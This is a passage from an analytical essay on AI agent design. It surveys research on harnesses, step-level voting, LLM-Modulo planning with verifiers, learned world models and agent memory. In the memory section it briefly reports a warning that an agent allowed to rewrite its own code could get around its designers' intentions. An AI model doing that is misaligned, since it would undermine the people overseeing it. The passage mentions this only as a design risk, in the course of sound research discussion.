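- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role divides the question into parts, another works on them with tools, and a third decides whether the work is finished or needs revision.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. At Level 2, Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. These figures exclude runs affected by a software defect, in which Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. Counting those runs as wrong answers cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. The defect mostly affected the two structured harnesses, so counting the runs as wrong understates their accuracy. Excluding the runs may overstate it, because the errors occurred when agents fetched web pages, and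 questions that need more pages may be harder.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the affected runs left out, the Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. In a statistical test covering all five models, the effect of the harness varied between models, but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the prediction. The results don't support the idea that stronger models depend more on the harness either, because GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a Level 2 gap of only 6 points.

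This would be strong evidence against the workaround view if the comparison didn't have serious confounds. Starace planned to let the models reason before answering, but switched reasoning off because pilot runs showed unpredictable costs. The study therefore tested whether strong models still need a planner and a rater with reasoning off, even though reasoning is much of what might make those roles unnecessary.

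The ReAct baseline also had different tools from the two structured harnesses, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The structured harnesses had the same tools as each other and improved Opus 4.7's results by similar amounts, which is consistent with the tools causing much of the gap between them and ReAct. Some runs were also missing for 15 of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level.

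Comparing only the two structured harnesses avoids the problem with tools, and some differences remain. At Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with planner-then-executor and 75% with planner-actor-rater, and all its runs finished. At Level 1, Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% with planner-then-executor, about half its score in its best harness. So structure can matter even when the tools are the same, but a structure that suits one model may harm another.

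### Harnesses designed for one kind of task

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. A harness written for the specific task beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

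This result and METR's seem to conflict, possibly because "specialised" means different things in the two studies. Anthropic and OpenAI tuned their harnesses for their own models and for programming in general. The harness for reproducing papers had instructions written for that one kind of task, some of which may have supplied information the general harness lacked. The paper-reproduction study also used older models, the newest being GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

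Kapoor and colleagues also report that, on a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. The agents used different models as well as different harnesses, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone. On the same benchmark, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in the other.

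Writing a harness for each kind of task takes a lot of work. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave that work to an agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The agent reads a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every harness tried so far, works out why they failed, and writes a new one. Ordinary software tests the new harness with a fixed model and adds the results to the folder, and the cycle repeats. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses.

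On three text-classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from a description of a case, the resulting harness scored 48.6% on average, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the context window. On 200 olympiad-level maths problems, five models scored on average 4.7 points higher with a harness that looked up similar solved problems than with no look-up, but only 1.3 points higher than with a standard text search. When the agent searching for a classification harness saw earlier code and scores but not the full logs, its best harness scored 41.3% on the tasks used for the search, compared with 56.7% when it also saw the logs.

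The results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the new harness, 74.7% in the hand-built harness the search started from, and 58.0% in Claude Code. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, 33.7% and 27.5%, respectively. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but a harness can fit a set of tasks too closely in less obvious ways. With Opus 4.6, the new harness also beat the hand-built one by only about one and a half tasks.

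*Meta-Harness* fits the bitter lesson described earlier, because a general method that uses a lot of computation replaced human design. Unexpectedly, the method produced another harness.

### Suppressing errors by voting on tiny steps

A harness can also make an agent more reliable without making any single answer better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into the smallest possible steps and had the model vote on each one. The harness asks for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, all its mistakes take the form of one wrong answer, and its attempts are independent. The right answer then wins with probability

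1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting through s steps is this number raised to the power s. The table applies the formula to a model that gets 99% of steps right, as in the earlier 100-step example. Requiring a lead of one vote is the same as accepting the first answer.

| Lead required (k) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | practically 0 |
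| 2 | 99% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of model calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. This works only if each call handles only a few steps. If one call had to produce 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy each, the whole answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts, which is too rare to build up a lead in a reasonable number of calls.

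Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The model's success rate per step was well above 99%, and with a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

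Real mistakes are not fully independent, because some steps are unusually confusing to the model. The harness therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were often signs that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and shorter ones roughly 0.1% of the time. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The method suits tasks with these features:

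- Someone can specify the steps in advance, or find them reliably along the way.
- Each step needs only a small amount of information about what came before.
- The harness can tell when two answers are the same.
- The right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

The last condition is essential, because voting makes a common mistake more likely to win. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right result to 23%. Extracting standard fields from a million forms might meet the conditions, but fixing an unfamiliar bug usually doesn't, because the hard part is deciding what the steps are, and two good repairs can look different. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having the insight to make a plan from carrying it out, and their main result covers only carrying it out. They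 also report promising early results in letting the system divide up multiplication problems by itself.

A short conventional program also solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge, so the puzzle shows what the method can do rather than a practical use for it. Voting can still help strong models as well as weak ones, because any model that sometimes makes random errors will fail a long enough chain of steps. This is a better reason than most of the benchmark gains to expect harnesses to remain useful, but it applies only to work that meets the method's conditions.

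### Why the results differ

Comparisons in percentage points favour the workaround view, because a strong model has fewer errors to remove. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI-written harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.8% to 75.0% and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker model gained more than twice as many points, but the harnesses removed nearly the same share of each model's errors, 51% for the weaker model and 46% for the stronger one. Having few errors left to remove also helps explain why harnesses made so little difference to models that already solved 96% of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

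The kind of task also matters. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to improve several harnesses, then gave each agent up to 128 attempts per task. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the agent repeated the question as its second search and never found the relevant article in 128 attempts. With the improved harness, it searched for a name it had just found and reached the article 125 times. A harness that changes what an agent can see may therefore make a previously impossible task easy.

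On tasks where all the information was available from the start, the improved harnesses mostly helped the model solve more often the problems it could already sometimes solve. In predicting criminal charges, the success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 points, but the number of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56 out of 100. On the hardest questions in two other benchmarks, none of the selected harnesses beat a basic harness with a larger model or more reasoning.

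Kim and colleagues count solving new tasks as a greater gain than succeeding more often at tasks the agent could already solve. That makes sense for research on self-improving systems, but more frequent success may matter more to someone who needs a dependable agent. In one experiment, *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) withheld past run logs and a handbook from the process that improves the harness. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts hardly changed, falling from 73% to 72%, but the share it solved all four times fell from 51% to 43%. In *SWE Atlas*, Codex raised GPT-5.4's average success rate by more than five points, but raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by only 0.3 points. Readers could not see either pattern from an average score alone.

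Reasoning might reduce the benefit of a planner or checker, but there is little direct evidence. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, raising the reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Switching reasoning on might therefore not have closed the gaps on GAIA, although those comparisons used older models.

Differences in tuning are easy to miss because they can consist of a few sentences in a prompt. In *AutoLab* (2026), models running in mini-SWE-agent tended to submit their work too early on tasks that required continued improvement, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to encourage persistence. Without that change, readers of a comparison would have blamed the small harness for a fault in its instructions. People who propose a new harness also usually spend more effort on it than on the rivals they test. In METR's comparison, the commercial harnesses had the advantage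 of being tuned for particular models, which makes their failure to win more informative.

### A test of the workaround claim

Comparing harnesses around a single model can't settle whether harness components are workarounds, because that claim is about what happens as models improve. Anthropic removed components one at a time from its application builder, but a decisive test would also remove them in pairs and repeat the experiment on several successive model generations.

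The tasks would have to get harder as the models improved, so that each generation still failed a similar share of them. Otherwise a component might seem to lose its value only because the benchmark had become easy. The researchers would also need to adjust the wording of each component for each model, repeat every run several times, and give the version without the component the same budget. If a checker triples the cost, for example, they should compare it with the model alone, using the same money for more reasoning or further attempts.

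The most useful measurement would be the share of errors that each component removes. If planners and checkers are workarounds for the weaknesses of current models, this share should fall towards zero with newer models, even on harder tasks. If a checker kept removing about half the errors through several generations of models, it would not be a workaround. This test would be of little use for evaluating permissions and audit logs, because they are not meant to raise the success rate.

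The *SWE Atlas* figures include a small version of this comparison. Claude Code's advantage over mini-SWE-agent was 3.1 points with Opus 4.6 and 3.0 with Opus 4.7. The two models are too close together, and the margins of error too wide, to say whether the advantage is shrinking.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed individual components from the harnesses of two models, one with 4 billion weights and one with 9 billion. On tasks held back from development, removing an "exit gate" lowered the smaller model's score by 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no clear difference to the larger model on the development tasks. Removing a file of lessons from earlier runs lowered both models' scores on the held-back tasks, by 0.120 for the smaller and 0.076 for the larger. The gate looks more like a workaround than the lessons do, but the models differed in size rather than generation,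 and each had a different harness.

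## Do agents need a separate planner or world model?

The planners in Anthropic's application builder and in the GAIA study were language models with their own instructions. But many researchers who say that agents need a planner mean a program that searches for a sequence of actions under exact rules, or a separately trained network that predicts what each action will do.

People want a separate planner or world model because the language model may be unable to plan, or because they want a guarantee that a plan is correct. Better language models have weakened the first reason a good deal, at least for problems that someone can state formally, but they have weakened the second much less.

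### A small planning problem

Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, describes a problem as a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one that satisfies the goal.

Suppose blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only kind of action is to move one block onto another block or onto the table. Its preconditions are that nothing is on the block being moved or on the block that will receive it. Its effects are that the block is in its new place and no longer in its old one.

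The two parts of this goal interfere with each other. If an agent starts by putting B on C, A ends up under two blocks. If it starts by clearing A and putting it on B, it can't then move B, because A is on top. The solution is to move C to the table, then put B on C, then A on B.

A person sees this quickly, but the number of states grows very fast as blocks are added. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million. A classical planner is a program that searches through such states, usually with an estimate of how far each one is from the goal. Researchers write problems for it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, using one file for the available actions and another for the objects, the starting state and the goal. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a program only has to go through the steps once, testing the preconditions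 and updating the state.

### The 2024 argument that language models cannot plan

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued from tests of the models of the time that language models can neither plan nor check their own plans. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. On 600 block-stacking problems written in plain language, the best of six models, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59%. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, no model solved more than about 4%. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, so they concluded that the models were mostly retrieving plans that resembled their training data.

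In graph colouring, where any two connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was as bad at verifying solutions as at finding them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes failed to recognise its own correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model can't do principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. This argument was more persuasive before reasoning models, which write more tokens for harder problems. The researchers anticipated this objection and said that asking for written steps changes the question. That may be true, but someone building an agent mainly cares whether the whole process produces a good plan.

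Their explanation for why other studies were more optimistic has held up better. They thought that many researchers had mistaken knowledge about planning for plans that can be carried out. A model can write a sensible wedding plan because people will sort out any clashes instead of following it literally. In the block example, "put B on C, then put A on B" is a fair description of the tower but fails as a plan.

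### The LLM-Modulo design

The same paper proposed a way to use language models for planning without trusting them, which it named LLM-Modulo. The main loop works like this:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Software, often with the model's help, translates the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. The critics test it. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for example whether every precondition holds or a trip stays within budget. Style critics judge softer qualities and can themselves be language models.
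4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it leaves the loop. The style critics don't all have to agree.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

For the tower, suppose the model first proposes to move B onto C and then A onto B. A hard critic runs these steps on its own description of the table. The first step is legal because nothing sits on B or C, but the second fails because C still sits on A. The controller reports this error to the model, which then proposes to move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. Each block is clear when it is moved and the final state matches the goal, so the critic accepts the plan.

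Planning researchers call a system sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo gets its soundness from the hard critics. Its completeness depends on the language model, because the critics can only check plans that the model generates. In early tests with VAL, a standard program for checking plans, as the critic, success rose to 82% on block stacking within 15 rounds and to 70% on a delivery problem. When the block-stacking problem used misleading names, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely generated a plausible plan.

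The design gives people a limited role. Experts help write the description of each kind of problem once, and users help clarify each request. Kambhampati and colleagues kept people out of the inner loop because reviewing every attempt would take too long, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer without realising it.

Many coding agents already use a loose version of this loop. An agent that runs a project's tests after each edit uses them as a hard critic, although tests usually cover only some of what the programmer wants.

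### Newer models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers also made a second version of every task, with random strings in place of the meaningful names.

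| System | Kind | Solved out of 360, ordinary names | Solved out of 360, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
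| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, is too small to mean much. In a delivery domain, Gemini solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that chance can shift a score by several tasks. The gaps between the two systems within some domains are much larger. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but Gemini solved only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who knew in advance which of the two to use in each domain would have solved 279 tasks. So a classical planner still adds ability on some kinds of problem, even alongside a leading model.

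The drop with random names shows that language models use the meaning of words when they plan. They may also remember similar problems. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names, and never recognised the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in those it didn't, so remembering familiar puzzles probably explains little of its success. It also wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The 2024 argument was that a language model could not make this kind of extra effort on harder problems.

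I take this as strong evidence that the 2024 claim no longer holds for the best models on formal problems of this kind.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes language models' planning abilities as contested, but the failures it cites come from earlier studies.

Weaker models still benefit from an external planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared having a model plan directly with having it write a PDDL problem for a classical planner to solve. Direct planning was competitive in some domains but much worse in others, such as block stacking, that require tracking the state carefully. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), writing the formal problem did at least as well as the alternatives, including direct planning, for all but one of the open-weight models tested. Harness comparisons show a similar pattern,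 with added structure often helping weaker models more.

Classical planners still have two advantages over language models. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Classical planners are also much better when the user needs the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

### What a guarantee adds

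Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. A user who checks the plans with VAL knows which 245 work, and can retry the rest or use a classical planner for them. A better model would fail less often, but its user would still need some kind of check to identify the remaining failures. The checker doesn't need to be good at planning, since it only has to follow the plan's steps.

A better model makes LLM-Modulo more efficient because it proposes a correct plan in fewer rounds, and the critic still provides the guarantee. Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how often the model fails and how serious a failure would be. It may not be worth having if the model fails once in 10,000 attempts and the task is easy to redo.

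Guaranteeing that a plan is the shortest possible is harder than checking that it works. Classical planners can guarantee a shortest plan by searching with a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by a language model with proofs that they never overestimate, so the guarantee comes from the proofs.

A verifier guarantees only what its specification covers. If block C is made of glass and the description of the blocks omits this, VAL will accept a plan that crushes C.

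The specification can be wrong because the user's request was mistranslated. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models turn the informal goals of video game testers into PDDL. The models were correct 92% to 96% of the time. Even with a perfect planner and checker, up to 8% of requests could end in a verified plan for the wrong goal. If models improve faster at planning than at understanding requests, such mistakes will make up a growing share of the failures.

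The description of the available actions can also be incomplete. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a test of Fast Downward, a classical planner, on 134 simulated household tasks. Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goals used terms from its action description, and none of the 75 whose goals used other terms, for heating, cleaning and cooling things. The EvoPlan system, which uses an open-weight language model, solved 98.5%. In this case the limitation was in the classical planner, which had no way to connect those other terms with the actions in its description.

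Much of the work people give to agents has no formal specification. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of essay writing, which depends on tacit knowledge and leaves little possibility of a verifier. The case for a guarantee is strong mainly where someone can write down what counts as correct.

### LeCun's six modules

A classical planner needs someone to describe every action. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a system that would learn the effects of actions for itself. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out the design at length, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules:

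- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts which states would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module expresses how bad a state is as a single number. Designers fix part of it, such as a penalty for damage, and a trainable part predicts future costs.
- The actor proposes actions and looks for the series with the lowest predicted cost.
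- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

A robot with this design would build the tower by predicting the results of its movements. Perception turns the camera image into a list of numbers that represents the blocks. The actor suggests some arm movements, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it, for instance by its distance from the finished tower. The actor then adjusts the movements and repeats the process until the predicted score is low. The modules are differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change to each movement would affect the score, and the actor uses this to choose its adjustments. The robot makes the first movement, looks at the blocks again and makes a new plan.

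Long tasks need more than one level of planning. An upper level plans in large steps, such as getting C onto the table, and each state it predicts becomes a goal for the level below.

LeCun proposed building the world model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It converts both the present and the future into abstract representations and learns to predict the future representation from the present one, rather than predicting images. This lets it leave out details that are hard to predict. A driver, for example, needs to predict what other cars will do but not how every leaf beside the road will move. Training must also reward informative representations, because otherwise the network could make prediction trivial by leaving out everything.

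This approach departs much further from current agents than adding a planner to a harness does, because it has no language model at its centre. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun still considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

### How well learned world models plan

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of actions. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, with each goal given as an image.

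It depended on intermediate goals, however. When *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gave the same kind of planner only an image of the final result, the planner never succeeded at picking up and placing an object. To move a cup, the arm must first make movements that take it further from the final image, but the planner kept searching for a direct route. Adding an upper level that chose intermediate goals raised success to 70% for a cup and 60% for a box, with 50 trials for each. The best alternative, a model that takes instructions in words and outputs movements, had success rates of 68% and 36%. This comparison is inexact because the two systems were given different kinds of goals, but the hierarchical planner also learned from far less data.

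*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gave each level of the planner its own representation. In a simulation, a single-level planner got a four-legged robot through a maze 18% of the time, while a three-level planner succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation. The upper levels kept the robot's position and discarded most of the detail about its legs. Both the intermediate goals and the separate representations seem to matter. A three-level planner with one shared representation did only a little more than half as well as the one with separate representations. A planner that used an upper level's representation to measure distance from the goal, but had no intermediate goals, succeeded 22% of the time.

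Adding levels sometimes made results worse. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a third level hurt performance on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

The results on video of real robots show how a learned world model can fail. The room differed between recordings but stayed the same within each, which made it easy to predict. The network learned to represent the room instead of the robot, so its plans were useless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training it to predict which action connected two states. They then compared its planned movements with those of human operators, but have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

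*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model together with an actor, a network that proposes actions. Across ten simulated tasks, the system succeeded 93.5% of the time, against 50.9% for an earlier world model that searched for actions without learned proposals. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it averaged 46.2%, against 10.9%. The actor and the world model share much of one small network, so they are less separate than LeCun's diagram suggests.

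These advances in controlling robots support planning at several levels, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent that issues refunds or repairs software needs a separate world model. The three 2026 planners mostly measure progress by the distance from a goal image, and no such image exists for a well-handled complaint. Zhang and colleagues list goals stated in words as future work. The planners also lack a configurator, and Meta AI said in 2022 that researchers had yet to work out how to build and train one.

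### A world model inside the agent

An agent might not need a separate world model if it develops one while learning to act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, any sufficiently capable agent must do so. The assumptions are:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern the effects of actions never change.
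- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A δ of 0.1, for example, means that it falls short of the best possible agent by at most 10%.

By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate this estimate, with an error of at most

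√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot's attempt to grip a block works 90% of the time. If δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within 4.5 percentage points of the true rate. If it can handle only two subgoals, the estimate could be off by as much as 45 points, which makes it nearly useless.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. A researcher could offer the agent two ways to succeed: press a left button and then grip the block successfully at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and then grip it successfully more than k times. A capable agent presses the button for the likelier outcome, so it presses the right button when k is 50 and the left when k is 99. If it switches when k is about 90, the probability that a grip will work is about 90%.

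Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals it can reach with its next action. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption of competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate, and the proof then requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

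Today's agents don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that an agent can return to earlier states, which it can't do after permanently deleting the only copy of a file. Agents must also be nearly as good as possible at every goal, but they fail every time at some tasks, as METR found with GPT-5. The theorem still counts against the idea that a language model can't have a world model simply because it produces text, since any agent that met the conditions would have one, whatever its architecture.

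Richens and colleagues draw a conclusion closer to LeCun's. They argue that if general agents have to learn a world model anyway, developers have less reason to avoid building one explicitly, and that an explicit one makes formal planning methods easier to use. The theorem is compatible with either approach.

### Why a separate model can still be useful

Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Extracting the model may also be impractical. In their experiment they had to estimate 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and an ordinary software project has vastly more possible states.

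A separate world model is easier to check and change than a language model. Developers can compare its predictions with what happened, or test a plan in it before the agent acts, which may also help with safety. If a company changes its refund policy, an engineer can edit one precondition in a PDDL file and know that the planner will apply it. A language model told about the new policy will usually follow it, but this isn't guaranteed.

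But a separate model isn't necessarily readable. The states in H-JEPA are lists of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues had to train more networks to turn them into pictures. A PDDL description is readable, but it takes work to write and fails on anything its author left out.

Language models can reduce that work. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a model draft the actions, preconditions and effects for an expert to correct. The expert can easily fix a wrong precondition but may not notice a missing one, and a verifier that relies on the finished description won't detect the omission either.

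## Do agents need memory outside the model?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so the harness has to save anything the agent finds out. By contrast, when an engineer corrects a PDDL file, the correction stays in the file and the engineer can still rely on it next month.

Resending everything in a large window may not replace separate storage, because models use long texts unevenly. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) argues that the amount of text a model can handle depends on the task. Leading models can find one phrase among more than a million tokens of unrelated text. Yet GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens, scored only 44 out of 100 on questions that depended on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text, and 0.1 on questions that depended on nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text. Newer models have probably improved, but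 doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs, so a bigger window alone doesn't help much with questions about pairs.

### One fact in four kinds of memory

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a scheme known as CoALA, which *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls the standard reference on agent memory. It borrows from psychology and from older AI programs, and divides memory into four kinds. Suppose a shop refuses refunds after 30 days but has agreed to give one customer, a school, 90 days. A refund agent could hold this exception in any of them:

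- Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision. When the agent finds the school's contract, the harness keeps the 90-day term beside the order number and puts both in the next prompt. Working memory can hold more than the prompt, because the harness builds each prompt from only part of it.
- Episodic memory records particular events. An entry might read: "On 3 March the school returned a projector after 80 days, and a manager approved the refund."
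- Semantic memory holds facts, such as "The school has 90 days to return goods."
- Procedural memory determines how the agent acts. Some of it is in the model's weights and some in the agent's code. An engineer could write the exception into the function that approves refunds, or train the model on examples of it.

CoALA connects these stores through a repeated decision cycle. Say the school asks to return a printer after 70 days. The agent retrieves the 90-day fact into working memory, reasons about whether it covers printers, and compares possible actions, such as giving a refund, refusing or asking a manager. It then carries out the best one, which may mean acting in the world or adding an entry to long-term memory. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own code is much riskier than letting it add facts or episodes, because the agent could introduce bugs or get around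 its designers' intentions.

The four names describe what an agent stores, and one folder of text files could hold all of it, so CoALA doesn't show that an agent needs four separate components. CoALA also says little about how stored information should change. *The Missing Knowledge Layer* criticizes it for applying the same update rules to facts and experiences. If the school's next contract allows only 60 days, the agent should replace the old fact, but the record of the projector is still true as history. An agent that treats the two alike might follow the old precedent and pay for the printer.

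Outdated entries can make an agent with memory perform worse than one without it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed over time. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory.

### Is a language model only procedural memory?

Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, use similar categories to argue for a different design. They compare a language model to human memory for practised skills, such as playing the piano. Training strengthens patterns through repetition, which works well in what they call "kind" environments, where rules are stable and feedback is clear. They expect this approach to fail in "wicked" environments, where rules shift and outcomes are ambiguous. For example, a customer who leaves a website after seeing a recommendation might be dissatisfied,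 distracted or undecided.

One proposal is to add a separate learner beside the model. The learner estimates which approaches work for each customer and revises those estimates as results arrive, using methods such as Thompson sampling. This method represents each estimate as a range of likely values, draws a value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. If a customer opened 8 of 20 morning messages and 3 of 20 evening ones, the learner would usually choose the morning but sometimes try the evening again. The learner passes its conclusions to the language model, which writes the message.

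The comparison with piano practice is only partly right. Weights also hold facts, since a model can say that Paris is the capital of France, and psychologists would class such knowledge as semantic memory. A model can also apply a new fact, such as "the school has 90 days", as soon as it reads it, while a pianist can't learn a new piece by reading one sentence. Wheeler and Jeunen also say that language models often fail at tasks that demand strict logical consistency, but the recent planning results contradict this for the best models.

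The model will not carry that sentence into the next session by itself, which is a good reason to add storage, but not necessarily a separate learner. The model might draw the same conclusions from its own notes, or run a statistics program when it needs one.

### What each method can lose

Engineers use the word "memory" for several methods that fail in different ways.

| Method | What the agent still has | What it can lose |
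|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the session so far | Any detail that the summary omits |
| Notes in files | Whatever the model chose to write | Events it did not note, and the evidence that a note is wrong |
| Retrieval | The original documents | Passages that the search misses |
| Session log | Every event, in order | Nothing from the record, but the agent may not look |
| Recursive language model | The whole input, as data for a program | Connections that the program does not check |
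| Consolidation | Reorganised notes, often with links | Details that the reorganisation drops or garbles |

A better model can predict more accurately what to keep during compaction, but it cannot remove the risk of losing something the agent will need. Suppose two sessions are identical except that the school mentioned its contract in one of them. If both produce the same summary, a model that has only the summary cannot distinguish the two sessions. *KVMem* (2026) uses this argument to show that a shortened version cannot be certain to keep everything an agent will need unless something reveals in advance what will matter.

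The timing of a summary also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web-research agent whose harness summarized its context at fixed intervals. One summary came in the middle of a line of reasoning and left out four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess.

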